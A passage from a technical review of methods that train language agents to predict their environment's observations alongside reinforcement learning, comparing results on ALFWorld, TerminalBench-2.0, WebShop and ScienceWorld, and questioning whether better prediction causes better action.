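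Using a large language model instead of the embedding model to judge predictions also worked badly. The judge sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no understanding of the environment. Agents trained on its graded scores succeeded in 3.6 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, and agents trained on its yes-or-no verdicts succeeded in 14.5 per cent.

The predictions became more accurate by a measure independent of the reward. Two people judged whether each prediction included everything that mattered for the task, without knowing which model had made it. The share of predictions that did so rose from 11 to 67 per cent on ALFWorld and from 13 to 61 per cent on τ² Bench.

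### Predicting the terminal while learning from reward

In May 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues put the prediction loss inside reinforcement learning. Their method, ECHO, trains on the agent's current attempts with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the tokens of terminal output. Every attempt now contributes to training, including those in groups where all 16 failed. ECHO doesn't need a separate world model or extra attempts, and the observations change as the agent improves and reaches new situations.

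Shrivastava and colleagues left one kind of text out of the prediction targets because the network memorised it within about 60 training steps. This was the standard warning that the software around the agent prints when a command is badly formatted.

Values of the weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.05 worked, but at 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into useless behaviour whose output was easy to predict. This resembles the dark room, although here prediction could affect behaviour only through the shared parameters.

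The main experiments used $\lambda = 0.05$ and three starting models. One of them, OpenThinker, is a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The table gives single-attempt success rates on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks, and on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark with 89 tasks.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO (%) | Held-out tasks, ECHO (%) | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO (%) | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO (%) |
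|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.70 | 5.17 |
| OpenThinker | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.64 | 7.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.17 | 10.79 |

Shrivastava and colleagues emphasise that ECHO roughly doubled the TerminalBench-2.0 score of both plain Qwen models. The smaller model succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts instead of 12. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The doubling for the larger model and the gains on the held-out tasks are more convincing.

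On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B with ECHO matched OpenThinker with GRPO, although only OpenThinker had been trained on expert demonstrations. On TerminalBench-2.0, it closed only half the gap to OpenThinker. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that predicting output teaches an agent how terminals respond, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

A later test by another group was less favourable. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on 50,000 logs from a stronger agent, then applied either GRPO or ECHO. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO raised the 4-billion-weight model's score only from 5.6 to 5.9 per cent, and lowered the 8-billion-weight model's from 12.3 to 9.6. OpenThinker's gain there was also small. Perhaps models that have learned from demonstrations have less to gain from ECHO, but that wouldn't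 explain OpenThinker's large gain on the held-out tasks.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues propose moving the prediction loss to the fine-tuning stage. Their method, ActObs, gives terminal output, which made up about 45 per cent of their logs, the same weight per token as the expert's actions. ActObs made little difference before GRPO. After GRPO, the smaller model succeeded in 7.2 per cent of single attempts, compared with 5.6 per cent when fine-tuned on actions only. The larger model did slightly worse in single attempts (11.0 per cent compared with 12.3) but solved more tasks when given 16 attempts at each (27.0 per cent compared with 23.6).

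The agents trained with ActObs also kept more variety in the commands they tried. Making the other agents' choices more random did not give the same benefit. This suggests that prediction can help exploration without a curiosity reward, by keeping useful alternatives from becoming too unlikely to be tried.

### Choosing what to predict

Much of what an agent observes is not worth learning to predict. A search page in WebShop contains product codes such as B07DKGJR74, which are effectively random. Learning to predict them can take up much of an agent's training, even though the agent isn't drawn towards them as a curiosity-driven agent is drawn to a noisy television.

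*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with a method called PaW. Like ECHO, PaW adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning, but it makes three changes.

First, it uses only the 75 per cent of steps where the policy was least certain what to do, presumably because the policy would learn less from the results of routine actions.

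The second change is to the loss. For a token to which the network gives probability $p$, PaW uses $1-p$ instead of $-\log p$, and drops the token once $p$ exceeds 0.2. The strength of the push on the network's score for that token is then

$$p\,(1-p) \quad \text{instead of} \quad 1-p.$$

For a fragment of a product code with $p = 0.001$, the push falls from 0.999 to about 0.001. For a more predictable word with $p = 0.1$, it falls only from 0.9 to 0.09. Lu and colleagues examined 1,000 of the lowest-probability tokens and found that 81 per cent were noise and only 0.2 per cent were critical to the task. But the loss reduces the push for any improbable token, whether the token is random or the network just hasn't learned it yet, so an important but very unexpected error message would also get almost no push.

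PaW's third change makes the weight of the prediction loss depend on how well the agent is doing. For each group of attempts at the same task, the weight is

$$\lambda_g = \max\left(1 - \frac{\bar{R}_g}{R_{\max}},\, 0\right),$$

where $\bar{R}_g$ is the group's average return and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible. If two of eight attempts succeed and the others earn nothing, the weight is 0.75. If all succeed, it is zero. The agent therefore learns mostly from prediction while it is failing and mostly from reward once it is succeeding.

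PaW raised GRPO's success rate with Qwen2.5-1.5B from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent on WebShop. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains were 3 and 4 points, no larger than the variation between runs. Gains on search-based question answering were about 1 point. PaW made training about 2 per cent longer.

Llama3.2-3B improved far more on WebShop, from 4.0 to 62.2 per cent. With GRPO alone, it almost never succeeded. With PaW, it began to succeed after a number of training steps and could then learn from the task reward. Among these methods, this is the clearest case of prediction getting an agent past the stage where reward provides no training signal, but it is one model on one benchmark.

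The choice of loss mattered more than the adaptive weight. When Lu and colleagues switched back to $-\log p$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than with GRPO alone, scoring 68.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 57.2 on WebShop. ECHO gives that loss a much smaller weight, which may be why it doesn't usually hurt performance in this way.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, also found ECHO unstable, and in some settings worse than reinforcement learning alone. Their method, DGS-WM, selects parts of each observation. It splits a search result into sentences, or a web page into blocks, and measures how probable each part on its own makes the response that the agent went on to write:

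$$s_j = \frac{1}{|u|} \log \pi(u \mid h, a, c_j).$$

Here $u$ is the agent's next response, $|u|$ is its length in tokens, $h$ is the history, $a$ is the action and $c_j$ is one part of the observation. The agent learns to predict only the parts of an observation that score well above that observation's average. If the agent searches for a film's director and then looks up that person's birthplace, the sentence naming the director should score highly, while a sentence about the film's budget should not.

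Gao and colleagues note that this score doesn't estimate whether the agent will eventually succeed. If the agent misread the page and looked up the wrong person, the method would select the sentence that misled it. Ran and colleagues nevertheless report consistent improvements on question answering and WebShop.

### What remains when the task reward is gone

The methods differ most in what they still need from outside. (WM-PPO, the method of Gao and colleagues, is not in the table because it keeps its world model separate and uses it to judge candidate actions.)

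| Method | What the agent predicts | How training scores the prediction | When | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Experience | Results of expert actions and of alternatives | Probability of the exact text | Before imitation | Expert demonstrations |
| Reinforcement World Model Learning | Results of its own earlier actions | Similarity of meaning, or shared wording for tool replies | Before any task-reward training | Embedding model and threshold |
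| ActObs | Terminal output in expert logs | Probability of the exact text | During imitation | Expert logs, then task reward |
| ECHO | Terminal output from its current attempts | Probability of the exact text, with a small weight | During GRPO | Task reward |
| PaW | Results of actions it was unsure about | Probability, with little push on very improbable tokens | During reinforcement learning | Task reward, also used to set the weight |
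| DGS-WM | Parts of observations that support its next response | Probability of the selected text, with less weight once learned | During reinforcement learning | Task reward |

Only Reinforcement World Model Learning improved an agent that had neither demonstrations nor a task reward. People still supplied the tasks and chose how to measure similarity. The method seems to need a fairly capable model. On τ² Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it learned about the environment to make better decisions, while Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter model improved substantially.

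Shrivastava and colleagues also took their best 8-billion-weight ECHO agent, which had already learned with the task reward, and trained it for up to 100 more steps on the prediction loss alone, without GRPO or the task reward. Success rose by 3.8 points on the held-out tasks and by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two less familiar sets of tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a fourth set.

For the three less familiar sets, the researchers kept only attempts in which every command was correctly formatted, because the agent could otherwise learn to predict its own malformed commands and unproductive loops. Performance improved most on the set that involved writing Python scripts, where error messages often identify the faulty line. It fell on the set where success depended more on files, settings and running processes that the output didn't show. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that this explains the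 difference.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best result during training on each set. Someone who couldn't score the tasks wouldn't know when to stop training.

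## Does better prediction cause better action?

Most of the gains in the last section were measured by comparing language agents trained with and without prediction. Such a comparison does not by itself show that better prediction caused the better actions, because it also includes any other effects of the extra training. For instance, the agent may have learned to write valid commands or to stop repeating itself.

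Better prediction may not lead to better action, because a world model can be right about almost everything and wrong about the one thing a choice depends on. Suppose a shopping agent's model correctly predicts 199 of the 200 words on the next page but gets wrong the word that shows whether the item is in stock. A model that got half the page wrong but that word right would have a much larger prediction error but be more useful.

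### Competence requires a model, but a model is not competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assumed an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. They also assumed that for every goal made up of at most $n$ subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

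The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. The agent must commit, with its first action, either to the gate opening at most $k$ times in the next 50 pulls or to its opening more than $k$ times. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. If the gate opens 30 per cent of the time, the agent's choice changes when $k$ is about 15, so anyone who varies $k$ can work out the probability. Doing this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

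$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065 if the agent is optimal, and at most 0.092 if it succeeds half as often as an optimal agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the state, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

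The theorem doesn't cover every capable agent. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. An agent trained for a single task may not need a full model either.

Although the theorem is a reason to expect that good general agents can predict well, it is no reason to expect that an agent trained to predict will act well, because a model does not choose actions. On the lock with 20 positions, an agent that could predict the result of every choice but chose at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. Two agents could even share a perfect model, with one always taking the action with the best outcome and the other the action with the worst.

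### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training adjusts the world model to assign high probability to observed transitions, while the controller uses the model to choose actions that earn reward. Improvement on one objective does not necessarily bring improvement on the other.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" (Lambert et al., 2020) compares 1,000 learned models of CartPole and 2,400 of a simulated running cheetah by how much reward a planner earned with each. Models that gave a higher likelihood to expert behaviour tended to earn more, with many exceptions. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states.

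They also searched for changes to a model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The original model earned a reward of 176 on CartPole, close to expert level. Altering only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its weights, reduced the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. Because they were looking for this failure, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. But *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of later work, reports that accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the resulting actions.

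One remedy is to make the model most accurate on the transitions that matter most for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce. However, this requires knowing a good path in advance, which is most of what the agent is trying to learn.

### Distractions that a model can learn

The noisy television misleads a curious agent because its images are unpredictable. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) introduces a distraction that is perfectly predictable. A simulated cheetah learns to run in front of a grid of coloured squares. The time step and part of the cheetah's last action determine which of 2,500 grids appears, and none of the grids helps it run.

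A world model can greatly reduce its prediction error by memorising the background grids, but this uses capacity it needs to model the cheetah's legs. DreamerV3's model reproduced the background accurately but failed to reproduce the cheetah. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Plain background | Predictable grids |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| DreamerV3 with policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 |
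| DrQ-v2, which has no world model | 736 | 565 |

When Hutson and colleagues showed the same grids in random order, DreamerV3 learned to run despite them. A model can't reduce its error on random backgrounds, so it presumably devotes less capacity to predicting them. The remedies for the noisy-television problem would not help with the predictable grids, because a model can reduce the error they cause. A reward for learning progress would even encourage an agent to memorise them.

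Policy-shaped prediction gives more weight to errors in pixels that strongly influence the policy's actions, averaging the weights over each object in the image. It also discourages the image encoder from recording the agent's last action, which the model already receives as an input. Each change alone recovered most of the gain on the grids. The encoder change scored 324, and a simpler weighting without objects scored 379. The weights come from a policy that is learning from the task reward, so the reward indirectly determines what the model should predict.

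### Errors on actions the data don't contain

A planner consults its world model about actions that may never have occurred in the training data. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, argue that this is why average error is a poor guide. Let $D(u)$ be the distance from the goal at which a plan $u$ would really end, and $\hat{D}(u)$ the distance the model predicts. The planner chooses the plan $\hat{u}$ with the smallest predicted distance, while the best plan is $u^\star$. They prove that

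$$D(\hat{u}) - D(u^\star) \le 2 \max_u |\hat{D}(u) - D(u)|.$$

If every prediction is within 3 of the truth, the chosen plan can appear to end at most 3 closer to the goal than it does, and the best plan at most 3 farther away. The planner therefore ends up at most 6 farther from the goal than it would have with the best plan.

The bound depends on the largest error among the plans considered, which can be large even when the average error is low. Suppose a model is exactly right about 999 plans and predicts a distance of 0 for another that would end 50 away. Its average error is 0.05, but the planner will choose that plan because its predicted distance is the lowest. Overestimating the distance usually does less harm, because the planner passes over that plan.

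In a simulated pushing task, You et al. trained three models whose errors on held-out data were within 8 per cent of the three models' average, but the planner's success rate ranged from 78 to 92 per cent depending on which model it used. Across all runs on two tasks, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for held-out error and 0.62 for a measure of accuracy on states that the planner's actions could reach.

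These figures come from only three runs per setting. The models also predicted about equally well, so the near-zero correlation shows only that small differences in prediction error don't indicate how well a model will control the robot. A much worse model could still control it less well.

### Training agents on the wrong answers

For language agents, Che and colleagues tested the assumption directly, in an audit published in September 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way as Reinforcement World Model Learning and changed only the reward:

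- With **true targets**, the reward is 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to what really happened, and 0 otherwise.
- With **mismatched targets**, the comparison is with a real observation from some other step.
- With **coin flips**, each prediction gets 0 or 1 at random.

If the gains came from accurate prediction, the mismatched targets and the coin flips should have removed them.

Each trained agent made 64 attempts at every test task in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts includes a success is

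$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For a task with 4 successes in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 6 per cent, pass@8 is 42 per cent and pass@64 is 100 per cent. Each score is averaged over tasks, so pass@1 measures how reliable the agent is, and pass@64 is the share of tasks it solved at least once. The agents played both with and without a list of the actions allowed at each step. Another language model judged whether their predictions were correct.

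| Reward in training | Correct predictions (%) | Pass@1, actions listed (%) | Pass@64, actions listed (%) | Pass@1, no list (%) | Pass@64, no list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| True targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |

Training on mismatched targets made the agent's predictions much worse than before training. Yet when the agent was given a list of actions, this training produced 89 per cent of the pass@1 gain from true targets, and training on coin flips produced 73 per cent. True targets still gave the most reliable agent, so correct predictions may have contributed, but they account for only 3 to 7 points of the 26-point gain. Without the list, the agent trained on true targets did worst of the three.

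Another training method, in which the agent learned to match the word probabilities of a teacher that had seen the next observation, showed a similar pattern. Giving the teacher a mismatched observation lowered pass@1 by less than 3 points when the available actions were listed. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, training on coin flips also gave a higher pass@64 than training on true targets, with 32 of 200 tasks solved rather than 23. But every agent there succeeded in less than 2 per cent of attempts, so this is a poor test of good decisions.

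### What the agents learned from coin flips

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent making fewer basic errors. Before training, 63 per cent of its actions failed even with the list, because it wrote them incorrectly or tried something impossible in the current state. After training on coin flips, 19.5 per cent failed.

| Reward in training | Failed actions, listed (%) | Working actions per attempt, listed | Failed actions, no list (%) | Working actions per attempt, no list |
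|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.3 | 10.6 | 98.4 | 0.5 |
| True targets | 19.4 | 18.9 | 65.3 | 10.0 |
| Mismatched targets | 14.3 | 20.9 | 49.6 | 14.1 |
| Coin flips | 19.5 | 20.2 | 55.7 | 12.3 |

Without the list, the untrained agent managed about one working action in every two attempts, so it was hardly playing the game. Its pass@64 of 1 per cent says little about how well it understood the household. The three trained agents' pass@1 scores there follow the same order as their working actions. With the list, the agent trained on true targets had the fewest working actions of the three but succeeded most often, so it may have chosen better. (Successful attempts also end sooner, which lowers the count.)

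With listed actions, the share of steps that agents spent repeating a cycle also fell, from 25 per cent to 2 per cent after training on coin flips and to 3 per cent after training on true targets. Trained agents more often compared several actions before choosing.

On average, random rewards favour no response over any other, so they don't push the policy in a consistent direction. The policy can still change through chance drift and through a small entropy bonus, included in all the GRPO runs, that favours more varied output. That bonus could help explain the longer reasoning and reduced looping, but Che and colleagues did not test it separately.

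Another of their controls is a reason for caution about the reversal without the list. They scored predictions against true or mismatched targets as before, but shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for the same step, so a prediction's reward was unrelated to its quality, much as with coin flips. Without the list, these agents reached a pass@64 of 44.9 and 63.1 per cent, compared with 74.1 for coin flips. The results from these three kinds of uninformative reward span 29 points, and the result for true targets, 52.9, falls within that range. One trained model per condition is too little evidence to conclude that learning correct predictions harms an agent.

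One possible reason for the spread is the number of useful updates. GRPO changes nothing when all eight rewards in a group are equal. If rewards were coin flips, this would happen in less than 1 per cent of groups, but it may happen often with real scores. It might also explain why Yu and colleagues, who developed the original method, gained so little from a reward for well-formed output, since the rewards are all equal once every prediction is well formed.

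Shuffling the rewards also gives some evidence that the original rewards helped. With listed actions, shuffling lowered pass@1 from 37.3 to 28.4 per cent for true targets and from 34.6 to 31.7 per cent for mismatched ones. But with mismatched targets, the share of correct predictions rose from 27 to 50 per cent as task success fell, so prediction accuracy does not explain why the unshuffled reward was useful there.

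### Would other models respond the same way?

All models in the audit belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The only test outside text used the family's vision version on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201, with a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 19 extra tasks. The test did not include an agent trained on true observations for comparison.

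Random rewards may work unusually well on these models. *Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported that random rewards improved a Qwen2.5 model's math scores but often failed to improve those of Llama and OLMo models. An agent that already writes valid actions and rarely loops would also have less to gain from training on noise. Rewarding predictions helped Yu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B agent on τ² Bench, but nobody has repeated that experiment with mismatched targets, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on correct predictions.

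The audit shows that an improvement after prediction training is weak evidence that better prediction improved the policy, unless a run with wrong targets improves less. This doesn't mean prediction is useless. ECHO and PaW add a prediction loss instead of a reward, so the coin-flip test doesn't directly apply to them, but training them on mismatched observations would be a simple check.

### Keeping track of a Rubik's cube

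Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) found a much closer link between prediction and action in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained small language-model-style networks from scratch to solve Rubik's cubes. Each network sees the colours of a scrambled cube once, then must write out all its moves without seeing the cube again. Some networks first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random sequence. All the networks then learned to imitate shortest solutions, and finally trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for solving the cube.

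The researchers measured how well each network tracked the cube by training simple classifiers, called probes, to read the colours from its internal activity. For each cube size, they compared 41 networks that differed only in how much prediction training they had received. The correlation between the probes' accuracy and the later gain from GRPO was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. Leaving out the seven networks that tracked the cube worst raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84.

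On the small cube, prediction training made learning from reward possible. A network without it solved about 0.01 per cent of cubes both before and after GRPO, while the network with the most prediction training improved from 12.9 to 37.7 per cent.

The result for the larger cube is less clear than the correlation of 0.84 suggests. The network without prediction training gained 6.4 percentage points from GRPO, from 12.1 to 18.5 per cent. The network with the most prediction training gained 6.1 points, from 38.3 to 44.4 per cent. Prediction training therefore made the network much better overall, but mainly by improving it before GRPO began. Gupta and colleagues leave out the weakest networks partly because those networks had so much room to improve on easy cubes.

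They also tested whether the networks used what they had learned. They replaced a network's internal representation of one cube with that of another and checked whether its next move suited the new cube. It did so more often in networks trained on prediction. The audit of language agents has no comparable test, although the cube study has no run with mismatched colours.

A difference between the tasks may explain the contrasting results. A network solving a cube has to work out the current state internally, and every square can affect the right move. An ALFWorld agent reads a new description after every action, and a pretrained language model can already predict that opening a fridge will show what is inside. Learning to predict probably adds more when the agent lacks that knowledge and can't observe the result. Even for the cube, when prediction and imitation had to share a fixed amount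 of data, the networks did best with only an eighth of it used for prediction, provided that training was long.

### Having a critic judge the predictions

In WM-PPO, which Gao and colleagues published in November 2026, a critic evaluates the predicted outcome of each candidate action. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, they kept the policy and critic fixed and also measured how well the agent chose actions using an untrained model's predictions.

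| How the agent chose | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 |
| Critic, using an untrained model's predictions | 61.7 |
| Critic, using the trained world model's predictions | 66.4 |
| Critic, using the true outcomes | 70.4 |

This is the most direct evidence that better prediction can cause better action, because the last three rows differ only in the accuracy of the outcomes. The steps of 4 or 5 points between those rows are less certain than the overall trend, since the gains over majority vote have standard errors of 2.5 to 2.8 points. The trained model exactly predicted 99.7 per cent of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects.

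WM-PPO trains the policy on these comparisons, so that it can later act without the world model. At each step, the policy samples four responses and carries out the first. Let $z_k$ be 1 if response $k$ contains the action whose predicted outcome the critic values most, and 0 otherwise. Each response then gets an extra training weight of

$$A_k = w\,(z_k - \bar{z}),$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the four. If one response contains the preferred action and $w = 1$, it gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The critic also learns from the average predicted value of the four, which helps it estimate the value of the current state.

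The factor $w$ protects against bad comparisons. The agent regularly returns to an earlier step, tries a different action and plays on to the end. If the actions the critic rated higher have recently led to better real outcomes, $w$ rises towards 1, and if they haven't, it falls to 0. The method keeps separate values of $w$ for small and large differences in predicted value, because the critic is much more reliable when the difference is large.

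With a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO had a success rate of 87.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 52.9 per cent on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5 and 39.3 per cent for ordinary PPO. Several variants show where the gain came from. The rows for PaW's loss and the frozen world model report single runs, and the others report averages over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
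| PPO | 63.5 | 39.3 |
| PPO with PaW's prediction loss | 85.4 | 35.6 |
| PPO with the extra attempts from earlier steps | 78.5 | 40.8 |
| Comparisons from directly learned action values | 84.4 | 46.1 |
| Comparisons from a frozen world model | 76.3 | 38.7 |
| Comparisons from an updated world model | 88.4 | 47.2 |
| Full WM-PPO, which also trains the critic on predictions | 87.5 | 52.9 |

On ALFWorld, 15 of the 24 points came with the extra attempts alone, before the agent used any predictions. Comparing candidate actions added most of the rest, but the agent could do this almost as well without predicting anything. A network that learned the value of each action directly from returns came within 4 points of the version that used predictions on ALFWorld and within about 1 on ScienceWorld, and its results varied between runs by more than these gaps. The world model helped most clearly in training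 the critic, where it added nearly 6 points on ScienceWorld.

PaW's loss doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good. Training with it worked nearly as well as WM-PPO on ALFWorld, but no better than PPO on ScienceWorld, where observations are long and tasks often depend on an intermediate step. Gao and colleagues tried three strengths of the loss on ScienceWorld and report the best result. Their own method, WM-PPO, used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO and requires an environment that can return to an earlier step. They tested it mainly on one 4-billion-parameter model.

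The frozen world model began as accurate as the updated one, but its predictions got worse as the policy improved and reached new situations. On ScienceWorld, the agent did no better with the frozen model than with PPO. Late in training, when the frozen model and the critic gave widely different scores to two actions with different real outcomes, the better action had the higher score only 53 to 64 per cent of the time. With the updated model, it had the higher score 88 to 93 per cent of the time.
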